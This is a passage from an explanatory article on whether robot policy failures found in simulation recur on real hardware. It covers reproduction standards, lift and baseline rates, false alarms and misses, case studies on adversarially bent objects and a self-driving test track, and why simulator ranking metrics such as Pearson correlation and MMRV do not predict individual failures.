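# Reproducing simulation-discovered robot policy failures on physical hardware

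## What counts as reproducing a simulated robot failure on hardware?

A robot policy is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. A learned policy is a neural network that takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and often a written instruction, and outputs motor commands many times a second. Engineers train the network on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error instead of programming the movements, then run it to find out what it can do. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a large network already trained on images and text.

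A policy that puts away a cup nine times in ten may drop it nearly every time the handle points the wrong way, and nobody can find that weakness by inspecting the network's weights. Developers therefore look for such weaknesses in simulation, where dropping a cup does no damage. Reproducing a simulated failure means setting up the same situation in front of a real robot and seeing the policy fail there too. This involves at least four tests, and a failure can pass some of them and not others.

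### Where simulated failures come from

A physics simulator stores each body's shape, mass, position and velocity. At each small time step, it computes which bodies touch, the resulting contact and friction forces, and how everything moves. A renderer then draws what the robot's cameras would see, and the policy receives these images in place of real ones. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) uses a simulated copy of a cheap tabletop arm. Its physics runs 240 times a second and its policy acts 30 times a second, so the simulator calculates contacts eight times per action.

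Simulated test beds differ mainly in where the scene comes from. In a hand-built simulator, developers model the robot, objects and surroundings themselves and choose values such as friction. A real-to-sim reconstruction copies a particular real scene from photographs or scans. Hickok's test bed is of this type, with a scanned room and about 60 household objects reconstructed from pictures of the real ones. *SimFoundry* (2026) builds such scenes automatically and uses them to evaluate policies for real one-armed and two-armed robots. A video world model is a generative network with no explicit physics. It predicts the camera images that would follow from the robot's actions, and the policy acts on those images. Hickok notes that released video world models often predict success on attempts that in fact failed.

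A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Its scenario is the set of fixed conditions for that attempt (objects, positions, lighting, physical properties, instruction). Scenario search is any automatic procedure that looks for scenarios in which the policy fails. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual steps to search over object shapes. A model that can interpret images picks points on the surface of a normal object, such as a screwdriver, and the program smoothly bends the shape by pulling these points in random directions. The policy, with its weights frozen, then attempts the task with each bent object in many parallel simulated environments, from random starting poses. The program scores each shape by the policy's success, copies the shapes with the lowest success, pulls a few randomly chosen points on the copies, and runs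 the rollouts again. Goel and colleagues then printed some of the worst shapes in plastic and tested them with real robot arms.

A search can be much cruder than this. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied a self-driving car that turns right while a hesitant pedestrian crosses. They randomly sampled 1,294 combinations of three timing and distance values, and the simulated car came too close to the pedestrian in 2% of them. They then ran seven cases on a test track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

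A test also needs a success checker to decide whether a rollout failed. In simulation, the checker is often a rule that reads object positions from the simulator, while on hardware a person or another model judges what happened. Hickok's rule for placing one object next to another requires the two outlines to end within two inches of each other and stay that close for five seconds, and the operator of the real arm scored by the same rules. Checkers make mistakes. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which the best of thirteen model-based failure detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. It also cites an analysis of failed episodes in which about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction never mentioned or that contradicted it. Such a failure can disappear on hardware even if the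 simulated physics was accurate. A simulator artifact is a failure that results from an error in the simulator itself and would not happen in the real world.

### One scenario, two failure probabilities

A policy can behave differently each time it runs in the same scenario. Many policies choose their actions partly at random, and on hardware, object positions vary by a few millimeters, while lighting and motor behavior also change. Fremont and colleagues ran one of their unsafe test cases four times on the track. The car's minimum center-to-center distance from the dummy was 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 meters, compared with 2.23 meters in simulation and a safety limit of 2.5 meters. The closest run was a collision, and the widest was uneventful. Some of the variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. But five runs of an identical simulation also produced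 different results, because of randomness or timing effects in the driving software or its link to the simulator.

So a scenario x does not simply fail or succeed. It has a probability of failure in simulation, s(x), and another on hardware, r(x). Nobody observes either one directly; developers count failures over some number of rollouts and estimate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, take apart the difference between two such estimates. Their quantity is an average over all the scenarios a vehicle meets in operation, but the same arithmetic holds for a single scenario:

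measured s − measured r = (measured s − true s) + (true s − true r) + (true r − measured r)

The outer terms are sampling error, which shrinks with more rollouts. The middle term is the simulator's bias, which remains until someone builds a better simulator. A search that keeps the worst of several hundred noisy scores selects scenarios partly because they scored badly by chance, so a selected scenario's simulated failure rate needs to be re-estimated with fresh rollouts before it is compared with hardware.

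The real scene also never matches x exactly. Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects into the overhead camera's view and placed the real objects to match, but even this careful method leaves small differences. A failure that disappears under such a small change is a boundary failure.

### Four meanings of "reproduced"

The easiest standard to meet is that at least one real rollout in the scenario fails. This proves that the failure is possible on hardware, which may be enough when a single occurrence is intolerable, as with a collision. But it is weak evidence that the search found a scenario where the policy is unusually likely to fail. A policy that fails 5% of the time in every scenario has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of failing at least once in ten rollouts.

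A stricter standard requires the real failure probability r(x) to reach a threshold, such as one half. The threshold must depend on what the robot is used for, since a failure rate that is acceptable for sorting socks is not acceptable for carrying hot soup. Goel and colleagues use a similar threshold in simulation, counting how many rounds the search needs before the success rate falls to half its value on the original object.

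Neither standard depends on why the policy failed. Under a third standard, a failure counts as reproduced only if the real robot fails in the same mode as the simulated one. A failure mode is a kind of failure with a common cause, such as a slipping grasp. The cause can differ even between real runs of the same test case. In the track test just described, the software had lost track of the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. In another unsafe run of that case, Fremont and colleagues blamed the planner, which kept switching between yielding and overtaking.

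Hickok gives a rough measurement for manipulation by comparing two policies, one trained and tested on the real arm and the other in simulation. A human labeled each failure as a wrong object, a bad grasp or a bad placement. In the 144 matched episodes where both policies failed, the labels agreed 47% of the time. Hickok's agreement statistic implies that chance alone would give roughly 36%. Different training data and object poses surely lowered the agreement, so the simulator does not account for all of the disagreement. Still, the fact that both policies failed in an episode is poor evidence that they failed for the same reason.

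The most demanding numerical standard requires a scenario to raise the failure rate by about the same amount in simulation and on hardware. If the rate rises by 40 percentage points in simulation, it should rise by about 40 on hardware. Testing this requires running both ordinary and altered scenes in each setting. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for manipulation, uses 30 rollouts of an ordinary scene and 30 of altered ones, half with a different-looking target object and half with the objects moved, in simulation and again on a physical copy of the scene. For failure rates, Zhao and colleagues define how close is close enough. They accept a simulator if its estimate is within a tolerance ε of the real-world estimate with confidence of at least 1 − α. They warn that two estimates may be close even though the failures behind them are very different.

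A hypothetical example shows how these standards can disagree. A policy puts mugs on a shelf and fails in 10% of ordinary rollouts, both in simulation and on hardware. A search finds a scenario with a glazed mug, its handle toward the robot and a lamp low on the left. In this scenario, 90% of simulated rollouts fail because the mug slips out after the fingers close on the handle. A technician rebuilds the scene on hardware and runs ten rollouts. For three possible results, the table shows whether each standard counts the failure as reproduced, using a 50% threshold and ignoring sampling error.

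| Ten real rollouts | At least one failure | Failure rate of 50% or more | Same failure mode | Same size of drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure: the mug slips | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 failures: the arm knocks the mug over | yes | no | no | no |
| 9 failures: the arm knocks the mug over | yes | yes | no | yes |

A single slip in ten trials matches the ordinary failure rate, so the scenario may be no harder than any other, even though the robot failed in the predicted way. Four knocked-over mugs meet only the weakest standard, but the policy is still failing four times as often as usual. A developer who dismisses the case as a simulator artifact would miss a real weakness that the search found for the wrong reason. With nine knocked-over mugs, the simulated and real failure rates are nearly identical, but a better grip would not prevent the failures on the real robot.

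Reproducing the failure mode matters most for fixing the policy, while estimating risk requires the failure rates in simulation and on hardware to match. Saying only that a failure "transferred to the real robot" is not enough for either purpose, because it doesn't specify whether the mode or the rate matched.

### Reproduction rate, baseline and lift

Once a criterion is on the table, a whole batch of simulated failures has a reproduction rate:

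reproduction rate = simulated failures that meet the criterion on hardware ÷ simulated failures brought to hardware

This number means nothing without a second one, the baseline failure rate, which describes the policy in scenarios that no search selected:

baseline failure rate = failed real rollouts in ordinary scenarios ÷ all real rollouts in ordinary scenarios

Dividing by the baseline gives the lift:

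lift = real failure rate in search-selected scenarios ÷ baseline failure rate

The reproduction rate is calculated over scenarios, while the baseline and the lift are calculated over rollouts. The two methods give the same result if every scenario gets one rollout and one failure is enough to count the scenario as reproduced.

Suppose a team tries 20 simulated failures once each on the robot, and the robot fails in 12 of them, a reproduction rate of 60%. If the policy normally fails half the time, 20 scenarios picked at random would have produced about ten failures. The lift, or the ratio of observed to expected failures, is 1.2, so the search found little more than an afternoon of ordinary use would have shown. If the policy normally fails only 5% of the time, random picking would have produced about one failure. The lift is then 12, and the search has found conditions in which the policy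 is unusually weak.

Lift has a ceiling because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) illustrates this with real data, although people chose the difficult scene rather than a search procedure. Two policies, π0.5 and FastWAM, each made 40 attempts per condition on a real arm, with and without a mirrored tabletop. The mirror raised π0.5's failure rate from 22.5% to 72.5%, a lift of 3.2. It raised FastWAM's from 40% to 90%, a lift of 2.25, when the largest lift possible from that baseline is 2.5. Both failure rates rose by 50 percentage points. Lift alone would make FastWAM look more robust to the mirror than π0.5, even though FastWAM fails more often with the mirror present. Studies should report both failure rates, from which readers can calculate the lift.

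### False alarms and misses

A pair of simulated and real rollouts has four possible results. The counts below come from an experiment in which Hickok ran five systems on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the real arm, with identical weights in both. Four were VLAs, and the fifth was a language model that writes control code and uses one of the VLAs for grasping. Hickok reports the counts for the two kinds of disagreement, and the other two can be calculated from the success totals.

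| | Fails on hardware | Succeeds on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | reproduced failure: 89 | false alarm: 10 |
| Succeeds in simulation | miss: 57 | agreed success: 69 |

A false alarm is a failure that occurs only in simulation, and a miss is one that occurs only in reality. Of the 99 simulated failures, 89 (90%) recurred on the real arm. But the real arm failed in 146 of all 225 rollouts, and no search had picked these layouts, so the baseline failure rate is 65%. The lift is therefore 1.4, meaning the real arm failed 1.4 times as often when the simulated rollout failed as it did overall. When the simulated rollout succeeded, the real one still failed 45% of the time, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than its simulated copy and easy to knock aside.

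All 34 simulated failures of the weakest system, a VLA called MolmoAct2, recurred on hardware. But it failed in 38 of its 45 real rollouts, so its 100% reproduction rate is only 1.2 times its real failure rate, a lift of 1.2. Six of the language-model agent's seven simulated failures recurred, and its real failure rate was 36%, for a lift of 2.4. Seven cases are too few to rely on, but the comparison illustrates that a high reproduction rate is easiest to get with a bad policy. Pooling the systems also makes the simulator look slightly more predictive than it is, because a weak policy fails both in simulation and on hardware whatever the layout.

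"False alarm" and "miss" are clearer terms than the more familiar "false positive", which has opposite meanings in this literature. Zhao and colleagues use it for a simulated failure that never happens on the road. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) uses it for a simulated success that was a failure in reality. That study replayed the recorded commands of real rollouts in a reconstructed scene, so the comparison excludes the policy's reactions and mostly tests the physics. The same simulator produced more misses than false alarms when packing a soft toy, probably because of simplified contact or friction, and more false alarms than misses when pushing a T-shaped block.

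Zhao and colleagues consider false alarms tolerable and missed hazards catastrophic. That is right for a safety claim, but false alarms still regularly use up hardware time for a team with one robot and a long list of simulated failures. Misses are harder to notice because search returns only simulated failures, so a team that tests nothing else on the robot fills in only the top row of the table. To count misses, a team also has to take scenarios that went well in simulation to the robot, as Fremont and colleagues did with five of their seven track cases.

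## How often have failures found by search recurred on real machines?

Two studies, one on robot arms and one on a self-driving car, have published enough hardware counts to answer this question with numbers. Together they tested six simulated failures on real machines, and in all six scenarios the machine failed more often than in the comparison condition. But the six came from several thousand simulated scenarios. One team picked its cases by looking at a plot, and the other gives no rule for its choice.

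### Bending a plug until the robot cannot insert it

Goel and colleagues searched for weaknesses in a grasp predictor called Contact-GraspNet, in policies that push a USB plug into its socket, and in a policy that opens drawers. Each search starts with an object that the policy can already handle, represented as a mesh of small triangles. A program marks 25 well-spread, numbered points on the mesh and draws it from four sides. From these images, a version of ChatGPT proposes groups of points that could be moved together to change the object in a sensible way, such as widening the rim of a bowl. In response to a second prompt, it ranks the groups, first by whether similar objects exist in the real world and then by how likely the change is to make the policy fail.

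The search moves the points in the winning group, called handles, and keeps other points, called anchors, fixed. The chatbot did poorly on parts such as USB connectors, so a person can also choose the handles.

Moving one handle by itself would only pull a spike out of the surface, so the program gives each triangle a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how the triangle stretches and turns. Holding the anchors fixed, it solves for the corner positions that match all the matrices as closely as possible, then adjusts the matrices until the handles reach their targets. The surface between the handles and anchors bends smoothly as the handles move.

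Call the handle displacements θ, and let success(θ) be the share of simulated attempts that succeed with the object bent by θ. The search wants

θ* = the θ with the lowest success(θ)

The simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, returns a score for each shape but no gradient, which would show what small change lowers the score fastest. The search therefore has to work by trial and selection, testing ten shapes per round and shifting half of the handles each time. Ten rounds test about 100 shapes for one object and one policy, and take between half an hour and four hours on a single graphics card. Each grasping score is an average over 64 attempts, and each insertion score is an average over 128. A grasp counts as a success only if the object stays in the gripper while the arm shakes it sideways by 10 centimeters.

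Across 22 household objects, the worst bent shape for each object cut grasping success by 76% on average, relative to the unbent original. A much simpler procedure, which picked handles at random from a pool of candidates and bent the object without optimization, cut it by 63%. So most of the drop comes from trying many bent shapes and keeping the worst, and the search's handle selection and optimization add the rest.

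For the hardware test, the team 3D-printed two plugs, a mustard bottle and a screwdriver in plastic. An xArm 6 attempted each plug 40 times from varied starting poses, and a Franka arm tried to grasp the bottle and the screwdriver 20 times each. The lifts in the last column are calculated from the published success rates.

| Object | Real success, original | Real success, bent | Simulated success, bent | Lift in real failure rate |
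|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% | 25% | 7.8 |
| Plug, second shape | 90% | 55% | 45% | 4.5 |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | not listed | 3.5 |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | not listed | 6.5 |

Chance does not explain these differences. The first bent plug failed in 31 of 40 attempts, so the 95% interval for its failure rate is 63% to 88%. If the original plug also got 40 attempts, its interval is 4% to 23%. These intervals and the ones below use Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. Even with 20 attempts per object, the intervals for the original and bent grasping objects do not overlap.

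The first plug also meets the demanding standard that success should drop by about the same amount in both settings. The success rate fell by 71 percentage points in simulation, from 96% with the original plug, and by 67.5 points on the arm. With the second plug, it fell by 51 points in simulation and by 35 on the arm.

Goel and colleagues call a failure catastrophic if success drops to half the original rate or less. By this definition, three of the four failures that were catastrophic in simulation were also catastrophic on the real arm. The exception was the second plug, where success fell from 96% to 45% in simulation but only from 90% to 55% on the real arm. It may have missed the threshold by chance, because the results of the 40 real attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 69%.

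It is harder to tell whether the real robot failed for the same reason as the simulated one. The paper gives examples from the real arms, such as a plug that rotates in the gripper when it touches the socket, but it does not count failure modes in the two settings, and its method is not meant to explain why a shape causes trouble.

A retraining experiment gives some indirect evidence. The researchers trained the insertion policy further in simulation, once on each bent plug together with the original. Without further training on hardware, real success rose from 22.5% to 90% on the first bent plug and from 55% to 82.5% on the second. If the real failures had come from something the simulator lacks, training in simulation should not have reduced them. A control policy given the same amount of extra training on the original plug alone would strengthen the argument, since more training of any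 kind might have made the policy more reliable.

Two features of the setup favored agreement between simulation and hardware. Isaac Gym represents each bent plug as a cluster of convex pieces, and the team printed that same cluster, so the real contact surfaces matched the simulated ones about as closely as 3D printing allows. A manufactured object with a slightly odd shape would match its scanned mesh much less closely. The insertion policy also came from a training method designed to transfer from simulation to real assembly, and on the unbent plug it already performed almost as well on the arm as in the simulator. Agreement should be lower for a policy that does much worse on hardware to begin with.

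The baseline is reasonable but incomplete. For grasping, the team printed the original objects in the same plastic as the bent ones, so material cannot explain the difference. But nobody printed a randomly bent plug or screwdriver. The lifts in the table compare a bent object with an unbent one, so they cannot show how much of the harm is specific to this shape and how much almost any bend would cause. Testing a few randomly bent plugs would have settled the question with little extra work.

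Most of the failures the search found were never tested on a real robot. The main grasping search tried about 2,200 shapes, but only two printed grasping shapes were tested on the real arm. The drawer policy and an insertion policy that uses 3D camera data were tested only in simulation, although five failure shapes were collected for the insertion policy and used to retrain it. The paper cautions that transfer to hardware "cannot be assumed universally across all tasks and object types", and the four shapes tested on hardware are too few to show otherwise.

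### A hesitant pedestrian on a test track

The driving study used Apollo 3.5, software that dates from January 2019, so its failure rates don't describe any car on the road today. It is still worth reading because Fremont and colleagues published the result of every track run, including those in which a predicted failure did not happen.

About 26 of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe, with the limit again set at 2.5 meters. On a plot of timing and walking distance, most of the unsafe cases formed a single cluster, and others lay apart from it, where the pedestrian started late. The track equipment could not easily stage a late start, so both unsafe test cases (F1 and F2) came from the cluster. Three marginal cases (M1 to M3) came from the same region but had stayed safe in simulation. Two more safe cases (S1 and S2) came from a region where all the neighboring cases were also safe.

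| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Unsafe track runs | Closest distance on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2 of 4 | 2.06 m |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 3 of 4 | 1.58 m |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 0 of 2 | 7.20 m |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 0 of 5 | 3.40 m |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1 of 3 | 1.94 m |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 0 of 3 | 2.79 m |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 0 of 2 | 6.36 m |

Fremont and colleagues write in their introduction that 62.5% of the unsafe simulated test cases led to unsafe behavior on the track, but that figure is the share of runs, 5 out of 8. The two unsafe cases both recurred, each in at least half of its runs.

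Both ways of counting give imprecise estimates. The 95% interval for 5 out of 8 is 31% to 86%, which is too narrow because eight runs of two cases provide less information than single runs of eight different cases. Two cases out of two are compatible with any true share above 34%.

In the other five cases, 1 of 15 runs was unsafe, or 6.7%. Dividing 62.5% by 6.7% gives a lift of 9.4. Ten of those 15 runs came from the marginal cases, which the team deliberately placed close to the failures, so the baseline is probably higher than it would be for ordinary driving, and the lift too low. But a second unsafe run among the 15 would have halved the lift. The search clearly helped find real failures, but 9.4 is only a rough estimate of how much.

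The only unsafe run outside F1 and F2 happened in M3. The simulated car stayed 5.85 meters away from the pedestrian, but the real one came within 1.94 meters. M3 had the second-largest simulated distance of the seven cases, so anyone judging risk by that distance alone would have ranked it among the safest.

The five recurrences also differ in seriousness and cause. One was a collision, and in another the car broke the 2.5-meter limit by 6 centimeters. In one unsafe run of F2, the software predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so driving on looked safe. In the other two, the planner wavered, as in the second run of F1. Reporting that F2 "recurred in three of four runs" therefore combines at least two different faults.

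To remove the error from starting the dummy by hand, the team recovered the actual timing and distances from four track runs and simulated each run five more times with those values. They compared paths by their largest disagreement, counting one meter or one second as one unit. Even with these corrections, the real car's path differed from the new simulations by 5 to 11 units on average, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by 1 to 4. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator reproduces the general behavior but cannot support guarantees about the real car, which seems right on this evidence.

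### Rankings, staged encounters and objects built to be dropped

Other searches have also been tried on hardware, but with much less counting of how often failures recurred. *ROBOMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to predict failures without running the robot for each new condition. The researchers first collect rollouts under different conditions, such as other table colors or dimmer light, and label each one a success or a failure. A network learns to turn the camera image and a short text into a list of 512 numbers, so that rollouts with the same outcome end up close together. A second network then searches this space by trial and error, earning a reward whenever the nearest labeled rollout is a failure. No robot, real or simulated, has to move during the search. The method then ranks conditions by how likely they are to make the policy fail.

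On a physical UR5e arm, the system ranked four objects from most to least failure-prone: bread, a red cube, a milk carton and a Sprite. This matched the true order, but Sagar and colleagues give neither the number of attempts nor the failure rates behind it. The system had already encountered three of the four objects, so the only new prediction was where bread belongs. A random guess would get that right one time in four, compared with one time in 24 for ordering all four objects.

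In simulation, where 21 unfamiliar conditions could be scored, accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% depending on the task. None of these results measure recurrence, because nobody took a failure found in the simulator and tried to reproduce it on the real arm.

Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) staged simulated failures on a real robot in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. In one of their tasks, a person sticks labels on packages while a robot arm stamps them, and the arm has to guess which package the person will reach for and go to a different one. The search varies where the packages lie and, in some experiments, how the simulated person behaves. It divides the encounters into a grid, for example by how far the robot travels and how long the two have to wait for each other, and keeps the worst encounter in each cell, so it returns many kinds of failure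 rather than repeats of one. A neural network saves time by predicting how each encounter will go, so that only the promising ones, up to 10,000 per search, run in the simulator.

In one encounter the search found, two packages lie behind the robot. The easiest move for the arm is toward the package in front, which the person is reaching for.

Bhatt and colleagues recreated four encounters with a real Kinova arm to check that the failures were "not just simulation artifacts". A volunteer copied the simulated person's motions while a depth camera tracked their hand. They report that the failures are reproducible in real interactions, by which they mean only that the failures will occur if users act in a certain way. They decided against letting people behave freely because such failures are so rare that a study would need very many participants.

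The test shows that the failures are possible, which is the weakest standard for reproduction. It doesn't measure how often a person would move like that. I still expect this kind of failure to recur more reliably than a slipping grasp, because the fault lies in how the robot chooses its next goal, and the same software makes that choice in simulation and on hardware.

*Adversarial Grasp Objects* (Wang, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial object as one that closely resembles a given object but is much harder for a particular grasping policy to pick up. The paper presents three algorithms that generate these shapes for two-fingered grippers, using the reliability score of Dex-Net, a Berkeley grasp-planning system. According to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, the planner predicted a 100% success rate for its chosen grasps, but the real success rate on the adversarial cubes and cuboctahedrons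 was 13%.

The simulation had predicted that these grasps would work, so each dropped cube is a wrong prediction, not a simulated failure that recurred on hardware. The algorithms did produce objects that are hard to pick up, but the gap between 100% and 13% mainly shows how much the planner overestimated its best grasp on them.

*AdvGrasp* (2025), a newer search over object shapes, comes closer to a controlled comparison. The experimenters filled hollow printed objects with lead balls until each weighed 1 kilogram, then tested them with a two-fingered gripper in one chosen grasp. At a force of 20 newtons, the gripper lifted a copy of a tomato soup can but dropped the adversarial version. Another object gave the same result at 30 newtons. Because the experimenters fixed the grasp, this tests the physics of holding an object but not how a policy chooses where to grip.

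The results also depend on the grip force. With enough force the gripper would probably hold both versions, and with too little it would drop both. Testing each object at only one force therefore shows that the adversarial shape is harder to hold, but not how often a robot would drop it in normal use.

A search can also change an object's appearance instead of its shape. In *Beyond the Patch* (2026), an optimizer working in simulation designs a surface pattern for a cube or cylinder that misleads a camera-based policy when the object is in view. The optimizer varies the lighting so that the pattern does not depend on one lighting condition. Printed versions misled the policy on a real robot in two settings, though slightly less effectively than in simulation. *Beyond the Patch* attributes the drop to lighting, shadows and print quality. The drop would presumably be larger for a search that,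 unlike this one, ignored known differences between simulation and reality.

*Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) also includes real-robot tests of a search that places 5-centimeter boxes where they block an arm's possible paths. The search targets conventional motion planners, so the results provide little evidence about learned policies.

### Who decides what reaches the robot?

Put side by side, these studies differ mostly in how much they counted.

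| Study | Search method | Searched or found in simulation | Tried on hardware | Hardware result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, plugs | trial and selection over bent shapes | about 100 shapes per search | 2 shapes, 40 attempts each | 77.5% and 45% failed | 10% failed with the original plug |
| Goel and colleagues, grasping | the same | about 2,200 shapes for 22 objects | 2 shapes, 20 attempts each | 70% and 65% failed | 20% and 10% failed with the originals |
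| Fremont and colleagues | random sampling of timing and distance | 1,294 cases, about 26 unsafe | 2 unsafe cases, 8 runs | 62.5% of runs unsafe | 6.7% of 15 runs in 5 other cases |
| Sagar and colleagues | learned search over changed conditions | a ranking of conditions | 4 objects | predicted order was correct | no failure rates given |
| Bhatt and colleagues | search for varied bad encounters | up to 10,000 simulated encounters per search | 4 encounters | authors call the failures reproducible | described as rare |
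| Wang and colleagues | three shape-generating algorithms | adversarial versions of simple solids | cubes and cuboctahedrons | 87% of grasps failed | planner expected none to fail |
| *AdvGrasp* | search over object shapes | adversarial versions of everyday objects | 2 objects described | both dropped | both originals lifted at the same force |

Only the first three rows give a failure rate next to a measured baseline, and they contain the six scenarios mentioned at the start. All six recurred, but they were far from a random sample of the failures the searches found, so they don't establish a lower bound on the share that recur. With a random sample, six out of six would put that share above 61% with 95% confidence.

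In both studies, reasonable choices about which failures were feasible to test may have unintentionally raised the recurrence rate. Several of Goel and colleagues' shapes had holes or thin surfaces that made printing unreliable until the team rebuilt the meshes from convex pieces. I would trust a contact simulation least on such surfaces, so a team that skips unprintable shapes may also be skipping many failures that exist only in the simulator. Fremont and colleagues took both of their unsafe cases from the main cluster, where a small staging error would probably still produce an unsafe case. The late-start cases they left out might have recurred less often.

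Selective publication can also inflate the reported recurrence rate. Suppose half of all simulated failures recur on hardware, and many teams each test two of them on a robot. Both will recur for about a quarter of the teams. If only those teams include the hardware test in their papers, the published rate will be 100% instead of 50%. This example doesn't prove that any of the teams discussed here left out a bad result.

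In a paper that introduces a search method, the robot experiment is meant to show that the method finds real problems. A simulated failure that doesn't recur on the robot looks like a defect of the method and takes work to explain, so there is a clear incentive to leave it out. The best evidence that partial recurrence is normal comes from the driving study, which was designed to measure the gap between simulation and track. Its reported results include three track runs that were safe even though the same cases were unsafe in simulation.

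Many searches don't test whether the failures they find recur on real machines. All the policy evaluations in *ROBOGATE* (2026) run in Isaac Sim, on 68 scenarios that range from ordinary to adversarial. A scripted controller solved all 68, which shows that none of them is impossible. It doesn't show whether a learned policy that fails in one of those scenarios would also fail on a real arm.

*VLAMotor* (2026) finds failures of vision-language-action models in simulation, generates new training data from them, and tests how well the repaired models work on a real robot. This may be a reasonable use of robot time for a team that wants a better policy. But extra training data can help a policy for other reasons, so an improvement after repair does not show that the simulated failures also occur on hardware unless the original policy is tested in the same scenarios there.

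## Does a simulator that ranks policies correctly also predict their failures?

A simulator that ranks policies correctly does not necessarily predict their failures. Few teams test simulated failures on a robot, so the usual argument for trusting a simulator is that it ranks policies in the same order as real tests do. That is good evidence for someone choosing between two policies. But scenario search depends on which scenarios a policy fails in, and a simulator can be wrong about those even if it is right about how often each policy fails, which is all a ranking depends on.

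### Pearson correlation and rank violations

Much of this practice goes back to SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real robots. Li, Hsu and colleagues presented it in 2024 in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They wanted simulated scores to rank policies in the same order as real-world tests, even if the scores themselves were inaccurate. They also introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which later studies report alongside Pearson correlation.

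Let Sᵢ be the success rate of policy i in simulation and Rᵢ its success rate on hardware, with averages S̄ and R̄ over all N policies. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) ÷ √[Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²]

The Pearson correlation coefficient is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line.

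MMRV counts only mistakes in the order, and weights each one by how much it matters on the real robot:

violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation and hardware order policies i and j differently, otherwise 0

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

So each policy contributes its single worst mix-up, and MMRV is the average of these. Here are four invented policies:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Worst violation |
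|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.10 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0.10 |
| D | 30% | 20% | 0 |

The simulated scores differ from their average of 55% by 25, 5, −5 and −25 points, and the real scores differ from their average of 45% by 25, −5, 5 and −25. The products of the paired differences add up to 1,200, and the squared differences add up to 1,300 for each set of scores, so r = 1,200 ÷ 1,300 = 0.92. Simulation misorders only B and C, which are 10 points apart on hardware, so MMRV = (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.05. If A and D traded simulated scores, simulation would reverse the real order, with r = −1 and an MMRV of 0.40.

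Neither r nor MMRV depends on the overall level of the simulated scores, so adding 10 points to every simulated score in the table would change neither. In Hickok's test of five systems, simulation overestimated success by 9 to 31 percentage points, yet r was 0.90 and MMRV was 0. The perfect MMRV is uncertain, with a 95% interval that reaches 0.169, because each system made only 45 attempts in each setting.

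### Equal success rates, different failures

A simulator can also predict a policy's success rate exactly while being wrong about every failure it predicts. Suppose two policies each attempt the same ten scenes once in simulation and once on hardware. Four scenes contain shiny objects, which the renderer draws badly, four contain heavy objects, which the simulator makes too light, and two are ordinary.

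| | Fails in simulation | Fails on hardware | Success rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | all 4 shiny scenes | all 4 heavy scenes | 60% |
| Policy Q | 2 shiny scenes | 2 heavy scenes | 80% |

The simulator correctly ranks Q above P, and its success rates match the real ones exactly. MMRV is 0 and Pearson correlation is 1. The correlation is always 1 for two policies in the right order, but here it would stay at 1 even with ten more policies whose simulated and real success rates also matched. Yet none of the six simulated failures recurs on the physical robot. A team using this simulator to search for failures would find shiny objects that the real robot handles well and miss the heavy objects that it fails on.

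Success rates do put some limits on recurrence. If a policy fails in a of n scenes in simulation and in b of the same n scenes on hardware, the number of scenes in which it fails both times lies between

max(0, a + b − n) and min(a, b)

If a policy fails in most scenes both in simulation and on hardware, some of those failures must occur in the same scenes. A good policy fails in few scenes, so its simulated and hardware failures can easily occur in different ones. Success rates are therefore least useful, for the policies closest to deployment, in predicting whether simulated failures will recur on hardware.

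Simulated and real success rates can be close even when the scenes are unrelated. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan et al., 2026) describes a fast, deliberately plain simulator built to find failure modes before deployment. The paper's picking policy succeeded in 79.9% of simulated attempts and 83.2% of real ones, and a version of the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 20.9% and 25.0%. Few simulators come this close. But the simulated objects came from a library of 915 digital models, while the main real test used 25 physical objects in places such as a kitchen and a meeting room. No simulated attempt has a real counterpart, so the agreement is no evidence about whether any particular simulated failure would recur on a real robot.

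### Going from policies to single scenes

Hickok's experiment is more informative because all five systems faced the same 45 layouts in both settings. The paper gives each system's success totals and the number of layouts on which the two outcomes agreed, and that is enough to recover the overlap. Agreements are the layouts where both attempts failed plus those where both succeeded, and the second group has n − a − b + (both failed) members. Solving for the overlap gives

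both failed = (agreements + a + b − n) ÷ 2

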